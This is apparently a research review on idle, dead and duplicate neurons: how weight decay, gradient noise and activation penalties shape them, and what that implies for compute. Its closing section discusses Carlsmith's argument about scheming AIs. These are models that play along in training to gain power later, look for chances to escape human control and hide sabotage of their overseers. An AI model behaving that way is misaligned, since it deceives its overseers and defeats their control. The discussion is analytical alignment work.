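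Other recent work finds overlap between neurons without finding copies. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines six neurons that together support one behavior, linked to the word "an" before a vowel. With almost every other neuron in the same six layers silenced, it tests all 64 combinations of the six. It measures the damage with the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions agree exactly. Removing any one of the six left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. With only two of the six left, the divergence stayed below 0.5 in four of the five pairs that included the strongest neuron.

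So several neurons could substitute for one another, though they contributed unequally. The test used 100 prompts on which the group was known to work, which favors this result. The neurons also sit in different layers and read different inputs, so adding their outgoing weights would not merge them. *DOCS* (2025) found that neighboring layers of open language models have similar weights, but neurons in those layers also read different inputs and can't be merged this way.

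*DOTResize* (2025) cites earlier work that called the redundancy of pre-trained networks "diffuse", meaning that many different random subsets of a layer's neurons can approximate the whole layer. Duplicate neurons could produce this result, but so could neurons that each carry a different mixture of the same signals, because any large enough sample would recover most of those signals.

Engineers can compress a network by merging similar neurons. The method in *Forget the Data and Fine-Tuning! Just Fold the Network to Compress* clusters neurons by similarity and merges each cluster, and on networks including LLaMA-7B it performed about as well as compression methods that use data. But the clusters need not contain duplicates, because a clustering algorithm returns as many clusters as the engineer requests, however different their members are. The method also has to correct the spread of the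 merged activations, which would be unnecessary if each cluster held exact copies.

### What happens when image classifiers get wider

If training produces duplicate neurons, a wider network should have more of them. In *Frivolous Units*, Casper, Boix and colleagues (2019) trained image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the usual width. The extra width never reduced accuracy, and they investigated what the additional units were doing.

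The study measured two properties, prunability and redundancy. A set of units is prunable if deleting it hardly changes the network's output. To estimate this, the researchers silenced random units and counted how many test images kept the same predicted label. A unit is redundant if its activation is a weighted sum of the activations of other units in its layer. Redundancy is broader than duplication, because a unit that always equals the sum of two others is redundant but is a copy of neither.

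A unit can be redundant even if deleting it would greatly change the network's output. Suppose a network needs one unit with an outgoing weight of 1, but has two units with identical activations and outgoing weights of 50.5 and −49.5. Together they produce the correct output, but deleting either one changes it by about 50 times the unit's activation. To remove one safely, an engineer has to add its outgoing weight to the other's.

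Casper and colleagues found that the effect of widening a network depended on the size of its starting weights. They trained versions of AlexNet, an early image classifier, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 without explicit regularization. With small random starting weights, wider networks withstood deletions much better, while the correlation between units rose only slightly. With larger starting weights, wider networks gained much less resistance to deletion but had far more correlated and redundant units. Both kinds of network kept their accuracy.

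In two larger architectures trained on ImageNet, prunability grew much faster than width, and redundancy grew at about the same rate as width. So some of the extra width goes into units that add little, but the measurements don't show that those units are idle. A network in which many useful units each contribute a little would also give most inputs the same labels after a few units were removed.

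### Why gradient descent leaves exact duplicates alone

A neuron's gradients depend only on its inputs, its own weights and bias, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, these quantities are all the same for both, so they get equal updates and stay identical. Jiang (2019), in *Why Learning of Large-Scale Neural Networks Behaves Like Convex Optimization*, concludes that once two neurons become duplicates, gradient descent keeps them that way.

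Weight decay does not separate duplicate neurons either, since it shrinks equal weights equally. The neurons can become different only if something treats them differently, such as dropout that zeroes one but not the other, or an optimizer that still holds different running averages for them from before they became equal.

Neurons that share only their incoming weights behave differently. Take two ReLU neurons with incoming weights (1, 1), no bias, and outgoing weights of 1 and 3. On the input (2, 1) both have an activation of 3. If d is 0.1 and the learning rate is 0.1, one step has these effects:

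| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight before | 1 | 3 |
| Outgoing weight after | 0.97 | 2.97 |
| Incoming weights before | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Incoming weights after | (0.98, 0.99) | (0.94, 0.97) |

The two neurons' outgoing weights move by the same amount because their activations are equal. Their incoming weights move by different amounts because the neuron with the larger outgoing weight has more influence on the loss. After one step, their incoming weights no longer point in the same direction, so the neurons have begun to respond to different features.

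Whether duplicate neurons keep separating depends on the loss around them. When someone copies a neuron in a trained network and divides its outgoing weight between the two copies, the output is the same for every division, as *A Tale of Two Symmetries* (2025) notes. These divisions form a straight line in weight space along which the loss is constant. According to *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025), the points on this line are usually saddle points. The gradient there is zero, but a small push that makes the copies differ lets the loss fall further.

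Sometimes part of the line is stable, and training can end there. Martinelli and colleagues trained many networks with one to five hidden neurons on a simple function of two inputs. Without biases, between 10% and 30% of random starts ended with at least two neurons that had the same incoming weights. With biases, almost all of the stable stretches disappeared. Earlier theoretical work predicts the same for networks with several outputs or several layers, which includes nearly every network in use.

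Random starting weights almost never produce two equal neurons, so duplicates would have to form during training. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that under gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, neurons that start out different never become exactly equal in finite time, though they can get closer. Jiang conjectures that new duplicates are unlikely because they would reduce the network's freedom and so tend to raise the loss. But real training takes finite, noisy steps, and the noise can pull neurons into identical clusters.

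### Near-duplicates that do useful work

Two neurons can have almost equal incoming weights and still be doing something that neither could do alone. Take a smooth activation function f and two neurons that read a single input x, with incoming weights of 1.01 and 0.99 and outgoing weights of 50 and −50. Together they add

50 × f(1.01x) − 50 × f(0.99x) ≈ x × f′(x)

to the output. For softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, f′ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1, so the pair passes x through when x is large and blocks it when x is very negative. This is a gated unit, much like the ones that language models build in on purpose.

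Suppose two neurons have incoming weights that differ by only 0.02 and outgoing weights of 50 and −50. A search for matching weights would flag them as duplicates, but merging them by adding their outgoing weights would give 50 − 50 = 0 and erase the computation. The risk is visible in Srinivas and Babu's formula, a₂² × |w₁ − w₂|², which gives 2,500 × 0.0004 = 1 for this pair, compared with 0.0004 if the outgoing weight a₂ were 1.

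Martinelli and colleagues found that training often moves towards such pairs. The incoming weights converge while the outgoing weights grow without limit in opposite directions, and the loss falls extremely slowly. They saw this in small networks with biases on every dataset they tried. It happened more often when the target function was rough, and at losses similar to those of ordinary solutions. They do not report whether it happens in language models, where weight decay would work against very large outgoing weights. Their result is still a reason to test merging neurons with near-matching weights before counting them as waste.

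### Does weight decay reward duplication?

The first explanation Gurnee and colleagues offer is that weight decay favors spreading a computation across neurons. A small example tests this. If the penalty is half the sum of the squared weights, a ReLU neuron with one incoming weight w = 2 and one outgoing weight a = 2 has a penalty of (4 + 4)/2 = 4. It outputs 4x for positive x. Two copies with w = a = 1.414 each output 2x, so together they compute the same function. Each has a penalty of (2 + 2)/2 = 2, so the total is still 4 and splitting the neuron does not reduce the penalty.

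Splitting a ReLU neuron into any number of copies does not change the minimum weight penalty (half the sum of squared weights). A ReLU neuron computes the same thing if its incoming weights double and its outgoing weights halve, so only the product of their lengths matters to the output. The lowest penalty for a given product is the product itself, reached when the two lengths are equal. Splitting the neuron divides the product among the copies, and the parts add up to the same total. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) prove a general version for networks with one hidden layer in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. Once the layer is wide enough to reach the minimum, the smallest possible sum of squared weights for a given function does not depend on the width.

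The tie holds only if the copies' outgoing weights point in the same direction. Suppose two ReLU neurons share incoming weights of length 1 and have outgoing weights (3, 0) and (0, 4). The products of their incoming and outgoing lengths are 3 and 4, so their lowest total penalty is 7. Merging them gives one neuron with outgoing weights (3, 4), which have length 5, so the lowest penalty falls to 5 and weight decay favors the single neuron.

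With GELU or SiLU, a neuron cannot trade incoming length for outgoing length, because rescaling the pre-activation changes the shape of the response. Each copy then needs the full incoming weights. With k copies that share the outgoing weights equally, the penalty is

k × |w|²/2 + |a|²/(2k)

Each added copy increases the first term and decreases the second. Going from one neuron to two adds |w|²/2 to the first term and subtracts |a|²/4 from the second, so it lowers the penalty only if |a|² is more than twice |w|². The table compares the cases.

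| Copies | ReLU, product of lengths 4 | GELU, \|w\| = 1, \|a\| = 1 | GELU, \|w\| = 1, \|a\| = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.25 | 3.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.67 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.13 | 3.13 |

Weight decay can therefore favor duplication in a GELU network such as GPT-2, but only for neurons whose outgoing weight vector is much longer than their incoming one. Copying such a neuron lowers the penalty, as rescaling it would in a ReLU network. The effect is weaker for neurons that fire strongly, because GELU is nearly the same as ReLU for large inputs. The penalty is also only a guide to what happens when language models are trained, because training usually shrinks the weights directly, which is not equivalent to minimizing a penalty with an optimizer like Adam.

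This reward favors copies with matching incoming weights. Very few neurons in GPT-2 have them, so the reward is probably not a major force there. A network also cannot get the reward just by lowering the penalty smoothly, because a second neuron must first come to share the original's incoming weights.

### Neurons that turn towards shared directions

In small ReLU networks, weight decay produces near-copies of neurons. Xu, Lin and colleagues (*Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, 2026) studied how neurons' incoming weights, biases included, come to point in a few shared directions, which they call condensation. ReLU neurons that share a direction have proportional activations, so one neuron can replace the whole group.

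They trained a network of 200 hidden neurons on four data points, starting from large random weights. It went through three stages:

1. The network fitted the data quickly, and its loss reached a minimum at epoch 447 (an epoch is one pass through the data). The neurons' directions were still widely scattered.
2. Weight decay shrank the neurons until their sizes levelled off at around epoch 16,000.
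3. The surviving neurons turned towards a few directions, and by epoch 80,000 they formed tight groups.

The error on new data fell only late in this process, as the learned function came to resemble the simple target.

Weight decay shrinks all of a neuron's incoming weights in proportion, so it cannot change the neuron's direction by itself. It does so indirectly, by keeping the network from fitting the data perfectly. This leaves a small error that grows as the weights shrink. Neurons in some directions would reduce the error more than neurons in others, and the gradient turns each neuron towards the nearest such direction. Xu and colleagues prove that, once the neurons' sizes have settled and under further conditions, the angle between neurons in a group shrinks exponentially.

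This is consistent with the tie between one neuron and several copies, as the penalty calculation shows. Suppose two ReLU neurons fire on the same training inputs, each has incoming weights of length 1 and an outgoing weight of 1, and their incoming weights point 60 degrees apart. Their total penalty is 2. On those inputs they compute the same thing as one neuron whose incoming weights are the sum of theirs. That sum has length 1.73, so the single neuron's lowest penalty is 1.73. Two copies pointing in that direction can compute the same thing for a total penalty of 1.73 as well. Weight decay therefore penalizes the single neuron and the copies equally, and the original pair more.

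Such alignment can have causes other than weight decay. *Embedding Principle of Loss Landscape of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) trained a network with 400 hidden neurons, starting from small weights, on 1,000 handwritten digits. When the loss had stalled partway through training, the neurons that were not negligibly small formed 58 groups, each with nearly parallel incoming weights. A network with one neuron per group had the same loss. The groups may not have lasted to the end of training.

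The evidence for condensation in transformers concerns attention layers and doesn't cover the neurons in feed-forward blocks. Xu and colleagues trained a small transformer on an artificial task and found that the rows of its first-layer query and key matrices, which determine what each position attends to, lined up under a weight decay of 0.8 but not without weight decay. *Complexity Control Facilitates Reasoning-Based Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2025) reports similar clustering in a query matrix. The weight decay of 0.8 is eight times the value that Cetin and colleagues used for their language model, although its effect also depends on the learning rate.

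Language models also train on much more data than four points or a thousand digits. Condensation leaves a network with about as many distinct neurons as the task needs, and Dravid and colleagues assume in their analysis that a language model has more features to represent than it has neurons. If that is right, the errors left over in training pull neurons in many different directions, and few neurons should end up pointing the same way.

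## Does anything in training remove or merge idle neurons?

Weight decay shrinks idle neurons, and the noise in stochastic gradient descent can push neurons to zero or make them identical. Engineers can also add a penalty on activity, which silences neurons that contribute little. All of these can leave a network with fewer independent weights, but they don't change the dimensions of its weight matrices, so by themselves they don't reduce the arithmetic the network does.

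### How far weight decay shrinks a silent neuron

A dead ReLU neuron gets no gradient, so weight decay is usually the only thing that still changes its weights. AdamW, a version of Adam that many developers use for language models, applies the decay as a separate step, which multiplies each weight by

1 − learning rate × weight decay

According to *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), 0.1 has become a kind of default weight decay for training language models from scratch. With a learning rate of 0.0003, this decay multiplies a silent neuron's weights by 0.99997 at each step, so they shrink as the table shows.

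| Training steps | Share of the original weight left |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 74% |
| 23,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 5% |
| 460,000 | about one millionth |

Real runs lower the learning rate over time, which slows the shrinking. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) compared the published recipes of recent open mixture-of-experts models, which use Muon with a weight decay of around 0.1 for most weights and lower the learning rate along a cosine curve to about a tenth of its peak. The learning rate then averages 55% of its peak, so 100,000 steps with a peak of 0.0003 would leave 19% of the weight, compared with 5% at a constant 0.0003.

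The weights never quite reach zero, and even if they did, the computer would still multiply the row on every pass.

Weight decay also shrinks neurons that fire rarely. At the rate in the table, the weights of a neuron that doesn't fire for 10,000 steps shrink by about a quarter. Unless the updates from its next firing make up the loss, the neuron keeps shrinking even though it sometimes helps.

### Why decay does not wake a neuron

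If weight decay shrinks a neuron's incoming weights and bias by the same factor c, the new pre-activation is

c·w·x + c·b = c × (w·x + b)

A pre-activation of −2 becomes −0.1 when c is 0.05, which is still negative, so the neuron stays inactive on the same inputs. *Spec2Weights* (2026) proves that a dead neuron stays dead in this way under plain stochastic gradient descent and AdamW, as long as the learning rate times the weight decay is below 1.

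Momentum can break the rule. Some recipes add the decay to the gradient, so momentum accumulates it and can carry the weights past zero. All the weights then change sign together, so every negative pre-activation becomes positive. With a momentum of 0.9, this happens when the learning rate times the decay exceeds about 0.0026. A typical recipe for image classifiers, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay of 0.0005, gives a product of 0.00005, far below that limit.

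If Adam includes the decay in the gradient, the decay is a dead neuron's whole gradient, and Adam rescales it to a standard size. Once Adam's running averages have adjusted, every weight moves towards zero by about one learning rate per step, whatever its size. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a weight of 0.02 would reach zero in about 70 steps, whereas AdamW would take 23,000 steps to halve it.

Because large and small weights shrink by the same amount, the pre-activation can change sign before they reach zero. Suppose a neuron has one input between 0 and 0.5, an incoming weight of 0.3 and a bias of −0.2. Its pre-activation is at most −0.05, so it is dead. After Adam has moved the weight and the bias 0.15 towards zero, they are 0.15 and −0.05. The pre-activation at an input of 0.5 is then 0.025, so the neuron fires again.

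In practice this form of decay removes far more neurons than it reactivates. *Adam Induces Implicit Weight Sparsity in Rectifier Neural Networks* (2018) analysed how the weights shrink rapidly and proposed deleting neurons whose weights had become negligible. *On Implicit Filter Level Sparsity in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) found that 47% of the features in a small image classifier became removable under Adam with this decay, and still 41% with leaky ReLU.

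*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports the same contrast in a GPT-2-style language model with 30 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Fewer than 1% of the feed-forward units ended up nearly unused with AdamW and a weight decay of 0.1, compared with 31% in one variant that used Adam with weight decay added to the gradient. AdamW also reached a lower loss.

### When a bias escapes the decay

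Many training recipes exempt biases from weight decay, so an idle neuron's weighted sum w·x shrinks while its bias b stays the same, and the pre-activation drifts towards b. If b is positive, the neuron eventually fires.

A neuron with b = 0.1 whose weighted sum lies between −0.5 and −0.2 on every training input has a pre-activation between −0.4 and −0.1, so it is dead. Once decay has halved the weights, the largest weighted sum is −0.1 and the largest pre-activation is zero. This takes about 23,000 steps at a factor of 0.99997 per step. After about 54,000 steps, the neuron fires on all the inputs. If b were negative, shrinking the weights would move the pre-activation toward b, which is below zero, so the neuron would stay dead.

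Many language models, including those that Cetin and colleagues trained, have no biases in their feed-forward blocks, so their idle neurons cannot become active again this way.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *How Does BN Increase Collapsed Neural Network Filters?*, used the same effect on purpose. They studied image classifiers with normalization, in which each filter has a learned scale and offset. Weight decay shrinks a silent filter's scale and offset in the same ratio, so the filter stays silent as both approach zero. They added a small positive constant that does not decay. Once the scale and offset are small enough, the constant outweighs them, and the filter starts to fire and learn again. This improved results on image classification and object detection.

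### Does decay pick out the useless filters?

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the filters that vanished were the least important to the network. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10 for nine rounds, raising the learning rate again at the start of each round, and counted a filter as collapsed when its scale fell below 0.001. Collapsed filters appeared from the second round onwards, and their number grew with each round while accuracy fell.

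Researchers took a network after its first round of training, shuffled the numbers within each of its weight matrices, and trained it for another round. Filters still collapsed. Shuffling destroys whatever the filters had learned, so far fewer should have collapsed if the trained network were pruning its own unimportant filters.

They also found that, at the same amount of arithmetic, the collapsed networks were no more accurate than networks with filters removed uniformly. When they trained a classifier on randomly assigned labels, which it could only memorize, it succeeded for four rounds but failed in the fifth, after too many of the filters it needed had collapsed.

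Zhou and colleagues trace the start of a collapse to noisy steps just after the learning rate jumps. The noise pushes a filter into a region where it stops activating, and weight decay then shrinks it.

### Invariant sets

*Stochastic Collapse* (Chen, Kunin and colleagues, 2023) gives the most developed account of how noise removes neurons. It starts from invariant sets, which are regions of weight space that stochastic gradient descent cannot leave once inside, whatever the learning rate, batch size or order of the data. The paper studies two kinds of invariant set.

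A neuron has **vanished** when its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights are all zero. This state is an invariant set, meaning gradient descent cannot leave it, for any activation function that is zero at zero, such as ReLU, GELU, SiLU or tanh. The neuron's gradients are all zero because its activation and outgoing weights are both zero. A dead neuron with large weights might still revive if earlier layers send it different inputs, but a vanished neuron outputs zero on every input.

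Two neurons in a layer are **identical** when they have the same incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights. They then get equal updates, so they stay identical, as the previous section explained. A layer of 5,632 neurons has 5,632 invariant sets in which one neuron has vanished, one for each neuron, and about 15.9 million in which two neurons are identical, one for each pair.

Random starting weights lie outside all of these invariant sets, so collapse matters only if training moves the weights towards one. Chen and colleagues found that gradient noise can do this because the noise weakens near an invariant set. When a neuron's weights are close to zero, its activation and outgoing weights are both tiny, so the random part of its updates is tiny too.

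An example shows why fading noise pulls weights towards zero. Suppose a weight starts at 1 and each step multiplies it by either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. A typical run shrinks towards zero, because one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. After 100 steps with equal numbers of each, the weight is 0.75 to the power of 50, which is less than a millionth. The average over all runs stays at 1 because a few runs become enormous.

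### The condition for collapse

For a single weight with an invariant set at zero, Chen and colleagues prove that training is drawn to zero when

loss curvature + ½ × noise curvature > 0

and is not drawn there when the sum is negative. Both curvatures are measured at zero. The loss curvature is positive if zero is at the bottom of a valley in the loss and negative if it is at the top of a hill. The noise curvature measures how quickly the variance of the random updates grows as the weight moves away from zero.

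| Loss curvature | Noise curvature | Sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 + 0.15 = 0.05 | the weight collapses to zero |
| −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 + 0.05 = −0.05 | the weight escapes |

In both rows, zero is a local maximum of the loss, so gradient descent without noise would move the weight away from it. In the first row, the noise is strong enough to hold the weight at zero anyway. The logarithm of the weight falls on average by 0.05 per unit of training time, so after 100 units a typical weight has shrunk to 0.7% of its starting size.

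The noise curvature is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size, so tripling the learning rate would turn the second row into the first. The switch happens at a noise curvature of 0.2.

Chen and colleagues tested the condition on a loss with two valleys and a hilltop at zero between them. With weak noise, simulated weights settled in the valleys. Once the noise passed the predicted threshold, they all ended up on the hilltop.

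They also worked out the case of a network with one neuron, one incoming weight and one outgoing weight, trained on targets with added random noise. The neuron collapses if

½ × slope of f at zero × learning rate × (noise level)² > signal

where the signal is the strength of the relation between inputs and targets. If the targets are half the inputs, the signal is 0.5. With tanh, whose slope at zero is 1, and a learning rate of 0.01, a noise level of 5 gives 0.125 on the left, so the neuron survives. A neuron with a signal of 0.05 would collapse at the same noise level. Noise therefore tends to remove neurons that pick up weak patterns, whether or not those patterns are real.

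A real neuron has thousands of weights, which makes collapse harder. A single weight can only move towards zero or away from it, but with many weights most random moves are sideways, and a sideways move always increases the distance from zero. Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization*, show that if the noise is equally strong in every direction leading away from an invariant set, noise alone can hold the weights nearby only when there is a single such direction. With more, the loss or weight decay must also pull the weights inward. The noise in real training is stronger in some directions than in others, so it may still help hold the weights near the set.

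Fading noise can also keep training from reaching the simplest solution. *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* simulated stochastic gradient descent on small artificial losses with a line of equally good solutions leading to the simplest one. When the noise faded in every direction near the line, the weights stopped on the line and never reached the simplest solution.

### Identical neurons in image classifiers

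To look for collapse in full networks, Chen and colleagues trained two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They replaced ReLU with GELU, because ReLU has extra symmetries that would complicate the count. They then counted each layer's independent neurons in three steps:

1. Discard as vanished every neuron whose incoming and outgoing weights are below 10% of the largest norm in the layer.
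2. For each remaining pair, join each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights into one list and compute a normalized distance, 2 × |w₁ − w₂|² ÷ (|w₁|² + |w₂|²). It is 0 for identical neurons and about 2 for unrelated ones.
3. Group neurons that are closer than a cut-off and count each group as one independent neuron.

In some layers almost all the distances stayed near 2. In others, more distances fell near 0 as training went on, and large clusters of neurons had nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. The share of independent neurons in VGG-16 dropped sharply between the seventh and eighth convolutional layers, where the number of filters doubles from 256 to 512. Chen and colleagues conclude that collapse counteracts the extra capacity.

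Some of these "identical" neurons are only similar. Chen and colleagues describe the cut-off both as a normalized distance of 0.1 and as a difference of 10% of the neurons' norms. For two neurons of equal length, a normalized distance of 0.1 allows their weights to point 18 degrees apart, while a difference of 10% allows less than 6 degrees. At 18 degrees, replacing one neuron with the other could visibly change the output. Chen and colleagues do not report merging the clusters to test this.

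Higher learning rates usually left fewer independent neurons, as the condition predicts, and so did randomly mislabelling more of the training images. Changing the batch size should have had the same effect as changing the learning rate, but it affected the number of independent neurons in complex ways. Chen and colleagues suspect that this comes from how training draws its batches and from random alterations to the images. Their explanation has not been tested, and the theory does not account for the result.

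They also trained at a learning rate of 0.1 for 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps before cutting it to 0.01. Although the training loss had stopped improving by step 10,000, networks whose rate was cut later had fewer independent neurons at the time of the cut and reached higher test accuracy. This fits their view that collapse prevents overfitting, but longer training at a high rate changes other things as well.

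### Noise or weight decay?

All of these classifiers used a weight decay of 0.0005, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of noise. Raising the learning rate increases both the noise and the decay per step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, a neuron that got no gradient would lose essentially all its weight within 100,000 steps from decay alone, and would be counted as vanished.

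Decay also favours both kinds of invariant set. *Remove Symmetries to Control Model Expressivity and Improve Optimization* (2024) explains that moving weights to the nearest symmetric point always lowers their sum of squares. If two neurons have weights of 1 and 2, the sum of squares is 5. Setting both to 1.5 lowers it to 4.5. The change usually alters the network's output, so it happens only where the loss does not resist much. (The previous section covered the cases in which decay does and does not reward duplicates.)

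*Symmetry Induces Structure and Constraint of Learning* (2023) argues that either weight decay or noisy finite steps can bring a network to these points. Because stochastic gradient descent cannot leave them, a network that trains on one task after another can only lose capacity. Weight decay probably caused some of the clusters in VGG-16 and ResNet-18 and noise caused others, but the published experiments don't show how many came from each. A run without weight decay would help to separate the two causes.

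### Residual connections and transformers

Residual connections make the definitions stricter. They add the value of a neuron in an earlier layer to a later neuron's own output. For the later neuron to vanish, both neurons' weights must be zero, because otherwise the earlier neuron's value is still added. For two neurons to be identical, the corresponding pair in the earlier layer must be identical too. Chen and colleagues think this is why the share of independent neurons in ResNet-18 went up and down from layer to layer.

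This restriction should not apply to a transformer's feed-forward neurons. The residual connection runs from the block's input to its output and adds nothing to the hidden values inside, so the ordinary definitions apply. Chen and colleagues left transformers out for simplicity, though they expect much of the theory to apply to them.

In one of the few direct tests, Ramachandran and Sra used AdamW to train a small transformer on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock). They measured whether pairs of feed-forward units met the collapse condition, adapted to AdamW, and found that it held at 50–62% of checkpoints. The units' average motion was towards each other at 63–74% of checkpoints, and the distance between a pair sometimes shrank by a factor of about 4,000.

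These pulls did not last. Sudden instabilities repeatedly interrupted the run and restarted the merging, and the mathematical guarantee covers less than one interval between instabilities. The results show that feed-forward units in a transformer can draw together, but not how many became identical. Ramachandran and Sra leave large-scale training to future work. They also found that weight decay, in addition to noise, drives merging in AdamW.

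In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) tested whether exact copies of neurons separate during training. They trained a small network, built a wider one by copying its neurons, and trained the wider one further. In simple networks, the copies stayed together under both stochastic gradient descent and Adam, so the extra width required more arithmetic without adding to the network's capacity to learn.

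Adding random noise to the gradients separated the copies. In simple networks, a single step with noise at 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start the separation, and dropout worked too. In vision transformers, which process images as sequences of patches, a small disturbance also made the copies differ, but they stayed close to identical.

Added noise and ordinary gradient noise have opposite effects on idle neurons. Ordinary gradient noise is the same for two duplicate neurons and fades as neurons approach an invariant set, while added noise acts on each weight separately and does not fade there. Dufort-Labbé and colleagues saw the same contrast with dead filters.

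Joudaki and colleagues also trained four kinds of network, including a vision transformer, on 40 image tasks in a row. The share of dead or duplicate units rose as accuracy on new tasks fell. This supports the idea that ordinary training moves networks towards states with dead or duplicate units, at least when tasks keep changing. For large language models, the most direct evidence is still Gurnee and colleagues' comparison of weights in GPT-2, which found very few duplicates.

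### Adding a penalty on activity

Weight decay and noise act on weights. Engineers can also penalize activations directly. Cetin and colleagues trained gated language models with ReLU and added this term to the loss:

penalty = coefficient × average absolute hidden value

The average runs over all tokens, neurons and layers. This is an L1 penalty, so it grows in proportion to each value's size, not its square. Its push on an active neuron is just as strong when the activation is 0.01 as when it is 10. If a small activation does not lower the prediction error enough to offset the penalty, gradient descent reduces it until ReLU cuts it off at exactly zero. Weight decay, by contrast, weakens as a weight shrinks and does not bring it all the way to zero.

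They tried eight values of the coefficient on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on about 30 billion tokens. Their recommended coefficient, 0.00002, cut the average number of active neurons per token from 911 to 29. At the highest coefficient, 0.0001, the average fell below one, although a few tokens still activated several hundred neurons. The tokens that activated the fewest neurons were predictable, such as pieces of web addresses, and those that activated the most were informative, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde".

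The table compares models with and without the recommended penalty. The model with the penalty ran on special routines that skip zeros. Accuracy is the average over seven tests of common sense and science knowledge.

| Parameters | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty | Speed when running | Energy per token | Speed when training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% | +17.0% | −11.8% | −1.5% |
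| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% | +18.1% | −14.6% | +7.1% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% | +18.8% | −15.0% | +11.6% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% | +20.5% | −17.0% | +21.9% |

Savings grew with model size, while accuracy barely changed. The comparison makes the method look slightly better than it is, because both columns use ReLU. The same 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 47.1% with SiLU, which most developers prefer.

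There is little room to strengthen the penalty without hurting performance. Cetin and colleagues write that performance held steady for coefficients up to 0.00003, but in one of their comparisons the model with that coefficient scored 44.8%, against 46.4% without a penalty, though it ran 25.5% faster.

### Dead neurons under the penalty

At the recommended coefficient, more than 30% of neurons died, most of them early in training. The numbers of active and dead neurons both settled after about 1,000 of the 30,000 steps, and stronger penalties killed more neurons.

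Cetin and colleagues tried two ways to keep neurons alive. In the first, they trained for 5,000 steps without a penalty, then raised the penalty gradually over another 5,000 steps to 15 times the recommended level. In the second, they checked after every step for neurons whose gate was negative on all inputs, and mixed 10% fresh random weights into those gates. Both methods almost eliminated dead neurons.

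| Training method | Accuracy | Loss | Active neurons per token | Speed when running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 46.4% | 2.255 | 911 | baseline |
| Recommended penalty | 46.2% | 2.297 | 29 | +17.9% |
| Recommended penalty, dead gates refreshed | 46.6% | 2.298 | 29 | +19.1% |
| Delayed, stronger penalty | 45.9% | 2.293 | 108 | +1.9% |

Refreshing the gates kept the number of active neurons per token at 29, so the speed-up comes from neurons that fire on only a few tokens and does not depend on neurons being dead. Reviving dead neurons raised accuracy by an amount small enough to be chance and did not improve the loss. The delayed penalty kept more neurons active for each token and lost nearly all the speed-up.

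### What lowers the arithmetic

Noise and decay can leave a network with far fewer independent weights than its matrices hold, but the number of multiplications depends on the matrices' dimensions and the code that processes them. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, a feed-forward block performs 3 × 5,632 × 2,048, or about 34.6 million, multiplications per token. If training made half of the block's neurons exact copies of the other half, the count would stay at 34.6 million until an engineer merged each pair and built smaller matrices, which would reduce it to 17.3 million.

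The activation penalty does not change the number of multiplications either, unless the special routines are in use. Even then, the computer has to calculate all 5,632 gates to find out which are positive, which takes 11.5 million multiplications. The remaining work for the 29 neurons with positive gates takes only about 0.1 million more. The total falls by two thirds, though more than 99% of the hidden values are zero. The measured speed-up is smaller still because the model does other work and sparse code runs less efficiently.

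A dead neuron therefore still uses computation in the sparse code, since its gate takes 2,048 multiplications on every token. Deleting the 30% of neurons that were dead would save about 3.5 million more multiplications per block. Deleting dead filters similarly reduced computation in image classifiers. Cetin and colleagues revived their dead neurons instead, and Dewulf and colleagues found that the published Laguna-XS.2 model still contained its dead neurons.

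## What do idle neurons show about whether training selects against waste?

Idle neurons are good evidence that ordinary training puts no pressure on a network to save arithmetic. They are much weaker evidence about whether training selects against wasted computation that makes a network perform worse, which is the question that matters most in the argument about scheming.

### Carlsmith's speed argument

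Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls an AI a schemer if it performs well in training in order to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its own training, and was trained with standard methods. One reason he gives for thinking scheming less likely is that a schemer has to do reasoning that other models can skip.

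A schemer has to work out that performing well in training serves its long-term goal. It also has to check whether it could now escape human control, and to tell real opportunities from traps. In the meantime, it may sabotage its overseers' work, which means hiding the evidence. Carlsmith thinks a capable model could plausibly make the initial decision to perform well quite easily. Checking for opportunities would be harder under close monitoring, and sabotage harder still, although a schemer doesn't need to commit sabotage.

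To estimate how much computation a model uses in deciding to play along, he imagines a network that performs fewer than 10,000 sequential steps on each input. If the decision takes at least ten steps, and the model starts its task only afterwards, scheming uses about 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1% of the computation.

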